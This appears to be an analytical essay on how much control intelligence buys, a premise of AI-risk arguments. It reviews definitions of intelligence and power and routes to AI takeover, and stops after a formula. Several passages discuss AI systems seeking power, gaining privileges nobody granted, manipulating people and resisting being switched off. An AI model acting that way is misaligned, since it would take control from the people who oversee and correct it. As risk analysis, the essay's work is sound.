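# How Much Control Does Intelligence Buy? Measuring an Assumption in AI Risk Arguments

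## The assumption and where risk arguments use it

Returns to intelligence are the gains in control that an agent gets from each added unit of intelligence, with everything else held fixed. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and choose well, apart from the position and resources an agent already has. Control is how far an agent can determine what happens in the world. Many people who warn of an existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, assume that control rises steeply with intelligence. Humans have the numbers, the money, the weapons and the legal authority. An AI system at odds with them would need some advantage to make up for all of that, and risk arguments usually propose superior intelligence.

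Around 2023, TruePath, a user of the forum LessWrong, stated the assumption plainly in a question titled *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*. TruePath wrote that most arguments for existential risk from AI assume that an agent's ability to control the world "increases rapidly with intelligence". Otherwise, TruePath argued, people could easily stay safe by remaining far more numerous and physically capable than the AI, or by keeping the computing power available to AI agents small compared with humanity's own. TruePath had seen no attempt to quantify the relation and proposed some measurable proxies. One is how the number of software exploits that researchers discover varies with their intelligence. Another is how intelligent effective politicians and media personalities are compared with how tall or good-looking they are. A third, if evolution selected for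 influence over others, is how widely these traits vary in the whole population. For intelligence beyond the human range, TruePath suggested something like the rate of proving new theorems.

The complaint is one forum user's impression, not the result of a literature search, but recent philosophical work makes it believable. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power from the claim that an agent with superhuman capabilities would be dangerous if it did, for instance because it would probably succeed. He defends only the first claim, and only in part. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also focuses on motive, and doubts that agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity. Someone who is pessimistic about motives still needs to answer the separate question of how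 much control a given amount of intelligence would bring.

### Squishy things, gorillas and superpowers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, illustrated the assumption in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He describes the ancestors of humans as squishy animals without claws, armour or venom, which no observer would have picked as the future makers of nuclear weapons. He then answers some common objections. Some people say that professional success takes more than intelligence, and he replies that charisma comes from the brain too. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, and he points out that humans had to invent both guns and money. On this view, intelligence made the resources that seem to compete with it.

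This is good evidence that more intelligence brings more control and that, given enough time, it brings a great deal more. It is much weaker evidence about what one agent could do quickly. Humans needed many thousands of years and a great many people to get from bare hands to rockets, and nobody on the savanna could have made a gun alone, however intelligent they were. The essay also counts charisma as part of intelligence, which is a broader definition than TruePath had in mind.

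In *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, Bostrom (2016) bases a prediction on the same observation. Humans owe their dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could therefore become extremely powerful. The researcher Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book. According to a summary in *Superintelligence 8*, the group's notes and discussion on one chapter, *slightly* expanded mental faculties made humans successful, so *substantially* greater intelligence would bring extreme power. This is a quantitative claim that control rises steeply with intelligence, since a small increase in intelligence led to a large increase in control and a larger one should lead to more.

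*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If control barely increases with intelligence from mouse to chimpanzee but increases steeply from chimpanzee to human, it is hard to see how anyone could infer from these cases how it changes above the human level.

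Two of Bostrom's terms recur in this literature. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) devoted a week of the reading group to it in *Superintelligence 7*. *Cognitive superpowers* are the skills that might let an AI gain such an advantage. Those in *Superintelligence 8* include intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing and social manipulation, and the group's discussion adds hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would not need every skill at the start, since strong AI research skills might let it build its own social skills. The discussion also raises the possibility that an AI with plenty of funds and roughly human powers of persuasion could win over human AI researchers about as well as one with superhuman persuasion. Money would then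 be substituting for intelligence, but nobody has measured how much money it takes to replace a given amount of intelligence.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, states the assumption as a separate premise, which is that a "seed superintelligence" would have both the intellect and the physical capacity to take control of everything useful on the planet, people included. Another premise is that cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals, which one could accept while rejecting the premise about control.

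### Returns curves

A returns curve plots an agent's control against its intelligence, with its resources and access held fixed. Access means the actions open to an agent because of its permissions, tools, legal rights and the trust of others. The curve's slope at any point is the return to a little more intelligence. On a *rising* curve, more intelligence brings more control, though perhaps only slightly more. On a *steep* curve, each unit of intelligence adds a lot of control. On a *flattening* curve, each unit adds less than the one before but always adds something, and control can still grow without limit. A *capped* curve approaches a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise control above.

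These invented numbers show the control that an agent would have after one, two, three, four and ten units of intelligence:

| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising at a steady rate | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Increasingly steep (control doubles with each unit) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 5,120 |
| Flattening (gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on) | 10 | 15 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
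| Capped at 20 (each gain is half the last) | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | just under 20 |

The steady and doubling curves are identical over the first two units, as are the flattening and capped curves. Someone who could observe only that range couldn't tell the two curves in either pair apart. This is a serious worry if the differences between people fall within that range.

### Chalmers on the capacities we care about

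The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most exact statement of the assumption in *The Singularity* (2010), which examines the idea that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent machines, and so on. To avoid relying on the notion of intelligence, he starts with a capacity G that is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. He then adds a capacity H "that we care about", such as the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. Most such capacities do not amplify themselves. They will grow with G only if they are correlated with it, which Chalmers treats as a substantive question for each H. Programming ability might rise sharply without a matching rise in the ability to solve social problems or wage war, which he calls a correlation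 obstacle.

Chalmers defines two strengths of connection. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), so that doubling G at least doubles H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. He needs strict tracking inside the loop, between G and the ability to create systems with G, but only loose tracking between G and H.

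Loose tracking is a weak condition. A curve that flattens badly, with each tenfold increase in G adding the same fixed amount of control, still satisfies it, but a capped curve does not. In Chalmers's own example, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grew by 10% per generation of machines, this would take 73 generations, compared with 49 if G and H rose in proportion. The argument for runaway self-improvement can therefore hold even if the return to intelligence is rather poor, because intelligence keeps growing.

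The argument then depends entirely on the growth. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that these growth assumptions lack support, and Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving forever, they would compound to only about 21%.

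Chalmers also points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The steepness of a returns curve has the same problem, because stretching the intelligence axis turns a steep curve into a gentle one. Rescaling doesn't change a comparison between two particular agents, such as how many people or how much money it takes to make up for one agent's lead in intelligence over the other. That comparison is closer to what the risk arguments need than a slope is.

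### Correlation and standard deviation

Chalmers uses "correlated" broadly, to mean that one capacity tracks another. Studies of people usually report *correlation* in the narrower statistical sense, as a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. The *standard deviation* is the usual unit of spread in a population. On IQ tests it is 15 points around an average of 100, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115.

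Suppose that in some town IQ and yearly income have a correlation of 0.3, and the standard deviation of income is $20,000. People with an IQ of 115 are one standard deviation above the average in IQ, so if the relation is a straight line, their income will typically be 0.3 standard deviations above average, or $6,000. In a second town with the same correlation but a standard deviation of $200,000, the same 15 points go with an extra $60,000, ten times as much. A correlation alone therefore cannot give the return to intelligence, even where intelligence causes the higher income.

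### Three routes to losing control

How steep the curve has to be depends on the supposed route to catastrophe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the standard case before criticising it, and distinguishes rapid destruction from a gradual shift of control. In a third route, people hand over control to AI systems because they find them useful.

Rapid takeover, in which one agent quickly overpowers everyone, requires intelligence to provide the most control, because one agent's lead in ability has to outweigh everyone else's combined resources before they can react. Grace mentions a variant in which minds only slightly above human level can come up with highly destructive ideas. The curve would then rise steeply just above the best humans, and takeover would not require very great intelligence.

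The argument from gradual accumulation needs a much weaker assumption. In Grace's outline, power and resources are more available to AI systems than to humans "on average", because the systems are far more intelligent, and the difference adds up over time. If AI systems begin with 1% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow at 10% a year while everyone else's grow at 3%, they will own more than half after about seventy years. The argument works even if the curve is capped, provided that the cap is far enough above the human level to maintain such an edge. Its weak point is that accumulation takes time, during which people could notice the trend and change the rules.

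People may hand control to AI systems even if greater intelligence adds only a little control. Tarsney points out that AI systems able to carry out complex plans could replace human labour and perhaps outperform it, which would give them enormous economic value. An employer would only have to find the machine better than a person for the price. The systems would then gain control through access that people grant them. But if people later want control back and the systems resist, the contest looks more like a takeover, unless the world depends on the systems so heavily that nobody dares to switch them off.

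TruePath writes that the arguments require a *single* highly intelligent agent to overwhelm humans' advantages. This is true of rapid takeover and fits the Karlsruhe reconstruction of Bostrom, but it is wrong about risk arguments in general. Grace's version of the standard case involves a set of AI systems. Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking would disempower humanity "in aggregate", and says he is less focused than some on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world.

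Giving up the single agent has a price, though. Carlsmith observes that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains. If a million copies overwhelm humanity, they do it partly through numbers and computing hardware, and the return to intelligence explains less of the outcome. One of the safeguards in TruePath's post then looks better than the post allows, because a limit on the hardware would also limit the danger. (Whether it would be easy is doubtful, given that companies make money by running more copies.)

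Carlsmith also goes furthest in avoiding the word *intelligence*. He uses it loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, excludes the broader sense of "achieving objectives", and says that very little depends on the term. His six-step argument relies instead on "advanced capabilities". An AI system has these if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together. The argument led him to put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised in 2022 to more than 10%.

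The change lets researchers test hacking or persuasion without first settling what intelligence is. But Carlsmith specifies only that such tasks grant power, not how much power a given margin over the best human would add. He concedes that some systems that meet his condition might not be very threatening, even in aggregate, and that the power attached to a skill can shift dramatically as society and technology change. The missing estimate matters most at his fifth step, where power-seeking scales up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. That step still needs a returns curve, but one that relates power to skill at particular tasks instead of intelligence.

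## Telling intelligence apart from control

Measuring the return to intelligence requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't already include control. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

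Patel's first definition has a more serious problem than the odd ranking. It makes "control rises with intelligence" true by definition, so no observation could count against it. It also makes it easy to switch between two meanings of "intelligent" in the same argument. Suppose AI systems are becoming more intelligent, in the sense that they score better on tests of mathematics and programming, and that agents who are more intelligent, in the sense that they achieve more of their goals, have more control. It doesn't follow that better test scores bring more control, because "intelligent" means something different in each premise.

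Patel then tries a narrower definition of intelligence, something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This skill can be measured, but he expects it to be only weakly related to power. He says the most powerful people don't have the most of it and suggests, without giving data, that extreme power might correlate with it even less than with height. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decide the outcome. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world, partly because he believes intelligence does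 more for nations than for individuals.

Some readers answered with questions. Would Trump achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points? Could someone with an IQ of 70 become president? These questions are better than asking who has the most power, because they vary one person's intelligence and leave the rest alone. Patel compares people who also differ in ambition, charisma, family and luck. Suppose control were the sum of ten independent, equally weighted traits, one of which was intelligence. The most powerful person among a few million would be about five standard deviations above average in control, but typically only about 1.6 above average in intelligence, an IQ of 124. Well over 100,000 people in the same population would be more intelligent than that person, even though every extra point of intelligence would still bring more control.

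In a long unsigned reply to Patel, posted under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer grants that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about society. But the writer argues that an AI trained on the right data could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition, and that thousands of its copies could cooperate. The first point is a fair objection to defining intelligence as shape rotation, since social understanding is also a cognitive ability. But any control gained through thousands of cooperating copies would come partly from their number. The writer also allows that such systems would gain control over the physical world only if people gave them the opportunity, so their control would also depend on access.

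### Universal intelligence

Patel's first answer is close to a respectable technical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

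- π, the agent, is a rule for choosing actions. It takes the whole history of what the agent has observed, done and received as reward, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent's money, body and job are not part of π.
- μ, an environment, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but an intelligent player would switch after noticing that the coins were biased.
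- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Goals enter the formula here, because each environment determines what brings reward. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.
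- E contains all environments of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist who earns 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in them scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55. A specialist who earns 0.1, 0.1 and 1 scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2. The generalist is more intelligent by this measure, but if both live in the third environment, the specialist does far better. Legg and Hutter similarly give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a low intelligence rating despite its skill at chess, because it could do nothing else.

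This avoids Patel's problem. Stalin's office was part of his environment, and anyone could have occupied it. The formula scores Stalin's own rule for choosing actions, across all environments. The score is still connected to success, since an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments, but it doesn't determine how well the agent would do in the actual world from a given starting position.

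Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which intelligence makes a player less likely to succeed. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when a player who says yes is shot. Players don't know about this exception. By then any intelligent player says yes every time, but someone who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter remark elsewhere that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

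Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are disputable too. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The dispute matters here because a score weighted towards simple environments is a poor guide to performance in environments like politics or war. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If they wouldn't, Υ would be a poor predictor of control, because humans control the planet.

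### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring all intelligence on a single absolute scale. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and the tasks' generalization difficulty. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

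*Generalization difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and compares the shortest program that performs well enough on the real test with the shortest program that was perfect in training. It is the amount of information needed to turn the training program into the test program, divided by the length of the test program. If the test program is 1,000 bits long and the conversion takes 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0.

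On this definition, skill is only the output of intelligence. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and Chollet does not count skill obtained that way as intelligence. Control is even less closely tied to intelligence than skill is. A ruler who inherited a network of allies and has practised politics for forty years may have a great deal of control without being intelligent in this sense.

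Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning may exclude too much for arguments about AI risk. A system trained on far more computer code than any person could read might be a formidable hacker even if it learned very inefficiently. Chollet would attribute its success to experience. The return to intelligence could then be small and the return to training enormous, but the harm to the people whose computers it broke into would be the same. Another writer, Luuk, also separates knowledge from intelligence, dividing competence into intelligence, knowledge and control. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it.

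Chollet's formalism can also bring control back into the measurement of intelligence, because whoever does the measuring has to choose a value for each task. Someone who gave most of the value to winning elections and closing deals would be measuring how quickly people learn to gain control. Learning to gain control is still different from having it, but it is much closer to having it than learning to rotate shapes is.

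### Optimization power

Yudkowsky, whose essay on squishy animals supplied one of the main arguments for steep returns, has also proposed a way to measure how strongly an agent steers the world. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good for the agent as the one that occurred. The agent's *optimization power*, in bits, is the number of times you have to halve the full set to get down to that fraction. It is 1 bit if half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, 2 bits if a quarter are, and about 20 bits if a millionth are.

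Suppose a machine has 20 switches and works only when every switch is in the right position. There are 1,048,576 possible settings, so an engineer who works out the right one has exerted 20 bits, and so has a child who copies it from a note. If the outcome alone determines the number of bits, we can't use that number to distinguish the engineer's reasoning from the child's luck in having the note.

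Optimization power is therefore a measure of control, or at least of successful control on one occasion. Defining intelligence this way would make Stalin count as highly intelligent simply because he got many improbable things he wanted. To address this, Yudkowsky divides optimization power by the resources used and requires success across many domains. Dividing by resources is the right idea, but it requires a common unit for money, hardware, soldiers and public trust, and no such unit exists.

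A footnote in the forum post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes a related puzzle, which is that people seem to exert more bits of optimization power than their limited means of output should allow. The proposed explanation is that human preferences are privileged because humans already exist in the world, which makes their preferences easy to point to. Existing institutions can also give a small output a large effect. A billionaire's signature takes a second to write and may move a factory to another country, because other people did most of the work earlier when they built the banks, the courts and the factory.

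### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of control that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. In communication theory, *channel capacity* is the most information a line can carry. Here the agent sends information by choosing its actions, and the information arrives as a later state of the world. If the agent's choice makes no difference to that state, no information gets through.

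In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of different states the agent can reach after a given number of moves. Suppose a person on a tiled floor can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. From the middle of a large floor, they can reach any of 5 tiles after one move (about 2.3 bits) and any of 13 after two (about 3.7 bits). From a corner, they can reach only 3 tiles after one move (about 1.6 bits) and 6 after two (about 2.6 bits). *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same state, as it would in a cell of a single tile.

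The result depends on the sensor, which in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) picks out only the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. Without a restriction like this, a prisoner who can arrange matchsticks in a million patterns has about 20 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a version of this problem, in which an assistant built to maximise someone's empowerment can prefer a control panel with broad influence over things the person doesn't care about to one that would let them achieve every goal they might have.

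Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions do. Suppose four buttons each produce a different drink, and someone switches the labels so that every label is wrong. There are still four actions and four outcomes, so empowerment is still 2 bits, but a person who trusts the labels will never get the drink they want.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, written POWER in capitals, takes an agent's position and asks how well it could do on average if its goal were chosen at random:

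POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here *s* is the agent's present state, and R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state. V* is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* by pursuing R as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into a kind of average reward per step.

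If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Three options give 3/4, and nine give 9/10. Each additional option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the value of empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER also requires a choice, the distribution of goals, and changing that distribution can reverse which of two positions has more POWER.

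A more important assumption, implicit in V*, is that the agent plays perfectly. POWER therefore measures the agent's position, not its ability. Turner and colleagues point out that this can have strange results. Some sequence of actions would lead you to choose a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

They respond with a second version that replaces perfect play with the best plan the agent actually knows. In their example, an agent chooses among a vast number of actions that eventually lead to five possible destinations. Two of these can each be reached by only one action, which the agent has to find. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts randomly scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has learned the way to the three easy destinations, and 5/6 once it can find all five. These scores form a simple returns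 curve: the agent improves while its position stays the same, and its control rises, flattens and stops at 5/6 because there are no more destinations. The agent improves mainly by learning about its surroundings, so this is only partly a curve for intelligence.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure that likewise does not assume perfect play. For each goal a person might have, they use a model of how that person would act to calculate the probability of achieving it, then combine these probabilities into one number. They compared this measure with empowerment and a third quantity in simulated random environments. The scores correlated, but the measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time. Two researchers using different measures of control could therefore disagree about who has more of it.

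### A locked room and a launch desk

Two hypothetical cases show what each definition measures. In the first, a genius is locked in a room with no visitors and no way to communicate. In the second, a fool has the authority to launch missiles at ten targets, and his subordinates carry out his orders at once. He can hit or spare each target independently, so his orders can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns of destruction.

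| Measure | Genius in the room | Fool at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | High | Low |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High | Low |
| Optimization power over the outside world | None | Large if he gets what he wants, close to zero if he ruins his own plans |
| Empowerment over the outside world | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| POWER, assuming perfect play | Low | As high as if a great strategist had the desk |
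| POWER, using the agent's own plans | Low | Higher than in the room, but lower than a great strategist's |

If the two people change places, their universal intelligence and skill-acquisition scores go with them, while the scores for empowerment and standard POWER, which assumes perfect play, stay with the room and the desk. Either of the first two measures can therefore serve as a definition of intelligence. Empowerment and standard POWER can't serve as the measure of control on a returns curve, because they depend only on the position. Putting a genius at the desk wouldn't change either score, so the return to intelligence would be zero by definition, which is the reverse of Patel's mistake. A useful measure of control has to depend on both the position and the person, as the second version of POWER does.

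The fool also shows that having a large effect is different from having control. If he starts a war that destroys everything he values, he has determined what happens to millions of people but failed by his own standards. A study of AI risk that counted only the goals an agent achieves would miss catastrophes caused by AI systems' mistakes.

Some readers will object that a genius wouldn't stay in the room. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* builds a theory of power around this thought. It describes "keyholder" power, which people have because the world contains locks that open for them in particular, such as a bank account that responds to a password or a throne that goes to the rightful heir. It treats intelligence as the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant you to have, as a hacker does. The author suspects that an AI with a great enough lead in intelligence could make a sudden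 leap in control this way, but doubts that any individual has managed a comparable leap since people began to allocate resources by privilege. The author also thinks such leaps may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks. The post relies on intuition and examples from fiction rather than measurements, but it shows that a test would have to observe how often more intelligent agents get past restrictions that stop less intelligent ones.

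### Control over nature and control over rivals

*Absolute control* is what an agent can bring about in the physical world, such as curing an infection or diverting a river. *Relative control* is how far an agent gets its way when others want something different. Everyone's absolute control can rise together. For example, harvests might improve everywhere if every agricultural scientist became more intelligent. An election would still have only one winner if every candidate became more intelligent, so the candidates' relative control could not all rise together.

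Suppose two rivals divide a prize in proportion to their skill. If both have 10 units of skill, each gets half. If one doubles to 20, that rival's share rises to two-thirds. If the other then doubles too, both are back to half. Each rival would measure a large return to intelligence, because the other's skill stayed fixed while theirs doubled, but neither ends up with a larger share than at the start. Legg and Hutter make a related point about IQ, which measures performance relative to a larger group. If everyone improved equally, nobody's IQ would change once the testers updated the scale.

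Arguments that AI could disempower humanity are about relative control. An AI system that could cure every cancer would have extraordinary absolute control over human biology, but its operators could still switch it off. Absolute control can become relative control, as when better chemistry leads to better explosives, but how much relative control it gives depends on who else has the chemistry. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER would tend to disempower others. They also cite game experiments in which one AI agent minimises a human player's empowerment and behaves like an adversary, while another maximises it and behaves helpfully. Both agents have some influence over the human's options, so measuring an agent's influence can't show whether the agent will expand or reduce those options.

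Crop yields and proofs of theorems are evidence about absolute control, while elections, lawsuits and chess games are evidence about relative control, because their results depend on the opponent. Evidence about one kind may not apply to the other, since greater intelligence may sharply increase one and hardly increase the other.

### Effective power

Intelligence is only one input to control, whichever kind one measures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, list the inputs in a formula for what they call effective power:

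P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η).

The letter *c* stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority, *k* for coordination with other systems and people, and η for the surrounding environment, including institutions and safeguards. Autonomy is a property of the deployed system, not the underlying model, since the same model may answer single questions in one product and run for days with tools and memory in another. A system's influence can also differ from its formal authority, because it may have technical access that nobody authorised or may sway the person who makes the decision.

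Sienicki and Sienicki leave F unspecified. They state that effective power is not a calibrated scale, that a system can be influential without having every factor, and that raising a factor doesn't necessarily raise the risk. Extra resources might go into monitoring, for example. The formula is a checklist and doesn't support any view about how much intelligence matters, but it helps state the problem. The return to intelligence is the change in P when *c* rises and the other factors stay the same, and an exchange rate is the amount of *r* or *d* that would make up for a given difference in *c*.

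In practice, the other variables rarely stay the same. Suppose a company replaces an AI model with a more capable one that has the same permissions, and the number of tasks it completes each day rises from 100 to 110. Impressed, the managers give it a budget and access to every department, and it now completes 1,000. The better model added 10 tasks a day with access held fixed, or 900 counting everything that followed from the change. The smaller number is the measure of the return to intelligence that researchers need for comparing agents, while the larger one is more useful for predicting what will happen in a company whose managers behave like that. Restricting the model to its original permissions could prevent 890 of the 900 additional tasks, but not the 10 it added before its access was expanded.

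## Measuring intelligence beyond the human range

A returns curve for AI needs an intelligence axis that continues past the most intelligent person, since arguments about rapid takeover concern that region. IQ can't simply be extended that far, because a score reflects a person's rank among other people. Test designers give their questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank into a position on a normal curve. Someone who does better than 97.7% of the sample gets 130, regardless of how many questions they answered correctly.

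IQ scores are based on rank within a population, so the population's size limits how high they can go. A sample of 2,000 people will typically include about three with scores above 145 and nobody above 160. If all eight billion people alive could be ranked, the top score would be about 195. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, the rank of the best performer among roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ people. No such population exists, so saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000, or even 300, could only mean that it outperforms everyone.

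Even within the human range, equal differences in IQ do not necessarily mean equal differences in ability. On a hypothetical test, the average person solves 20 puzzles, someone at the 84th percentile solves 25, and someone at the 98th solves 50. Their IQs are about 100, 115 and 130. The first 15 IQ points correspond to 5 more puzzles, and the next 15 points correspond to 25 more, because converting raw scores to IQs preserves their order but not the distances between them.

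A usable scale needs an anchor in human ability, so that you can tell which score corresponds to an average person and which to the best expert. One unit has to represent the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Otherwise the returns curve has the rescaling problem that Chalmers raised. The scale also can't have a ceiling in the range that matters, because all systems above the ceiling would get the same score. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence doesn't depend on ranks in a population, but nobody can calculate it.

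### Elo ratings

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, whose unit has a definite meaning. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 should average 0.76 points per game against one rated 1,800, and so should a player rated 3,000 against one rated 2,800. The formula sets no maximum rating, and people and programs can share a scale if they play each other.

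But the interval represents how often one player beats another, not how much better that player is. Someone with a 400-point lead should score an average of 0.91 per game. If coin tosses decided half the games, that average would fall to 0.70 and the lead would shrink to about 150 points, although neither player had changed. A 400-point lead therefore reflects a much bigger difference in skill in a game with a lot of luck than in a game without any.

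Elo ratings also don't measure distance from perfect play. The formula for predicting results uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction. Two programs that draw all their games against each other will have equal ratings, whether they both play perfectly or both keep missing the same wins. Estimating the headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one, requires another method. Chess ratings also don't measure ability at anything other than chess.

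### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI model on the same set. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

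In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the crossing point requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve extends into a region with hardly any data, and a few lucky successes can move the crossing point by many hours.

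METR could add longer tasks, although timing people on projects that last for months would be expensive. More fundamentally, a task that no person could complete has no human completion time. Longer tasks also don't always require more intelligence. Checking 200 invoices takes twice as long as checking 100 but is no harder.

Researchers who model self-improving AI have often avoided the difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that recent models tend to track the computational efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence. In these models, the amount of AI labour, L, is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency, A:

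L = C × A.

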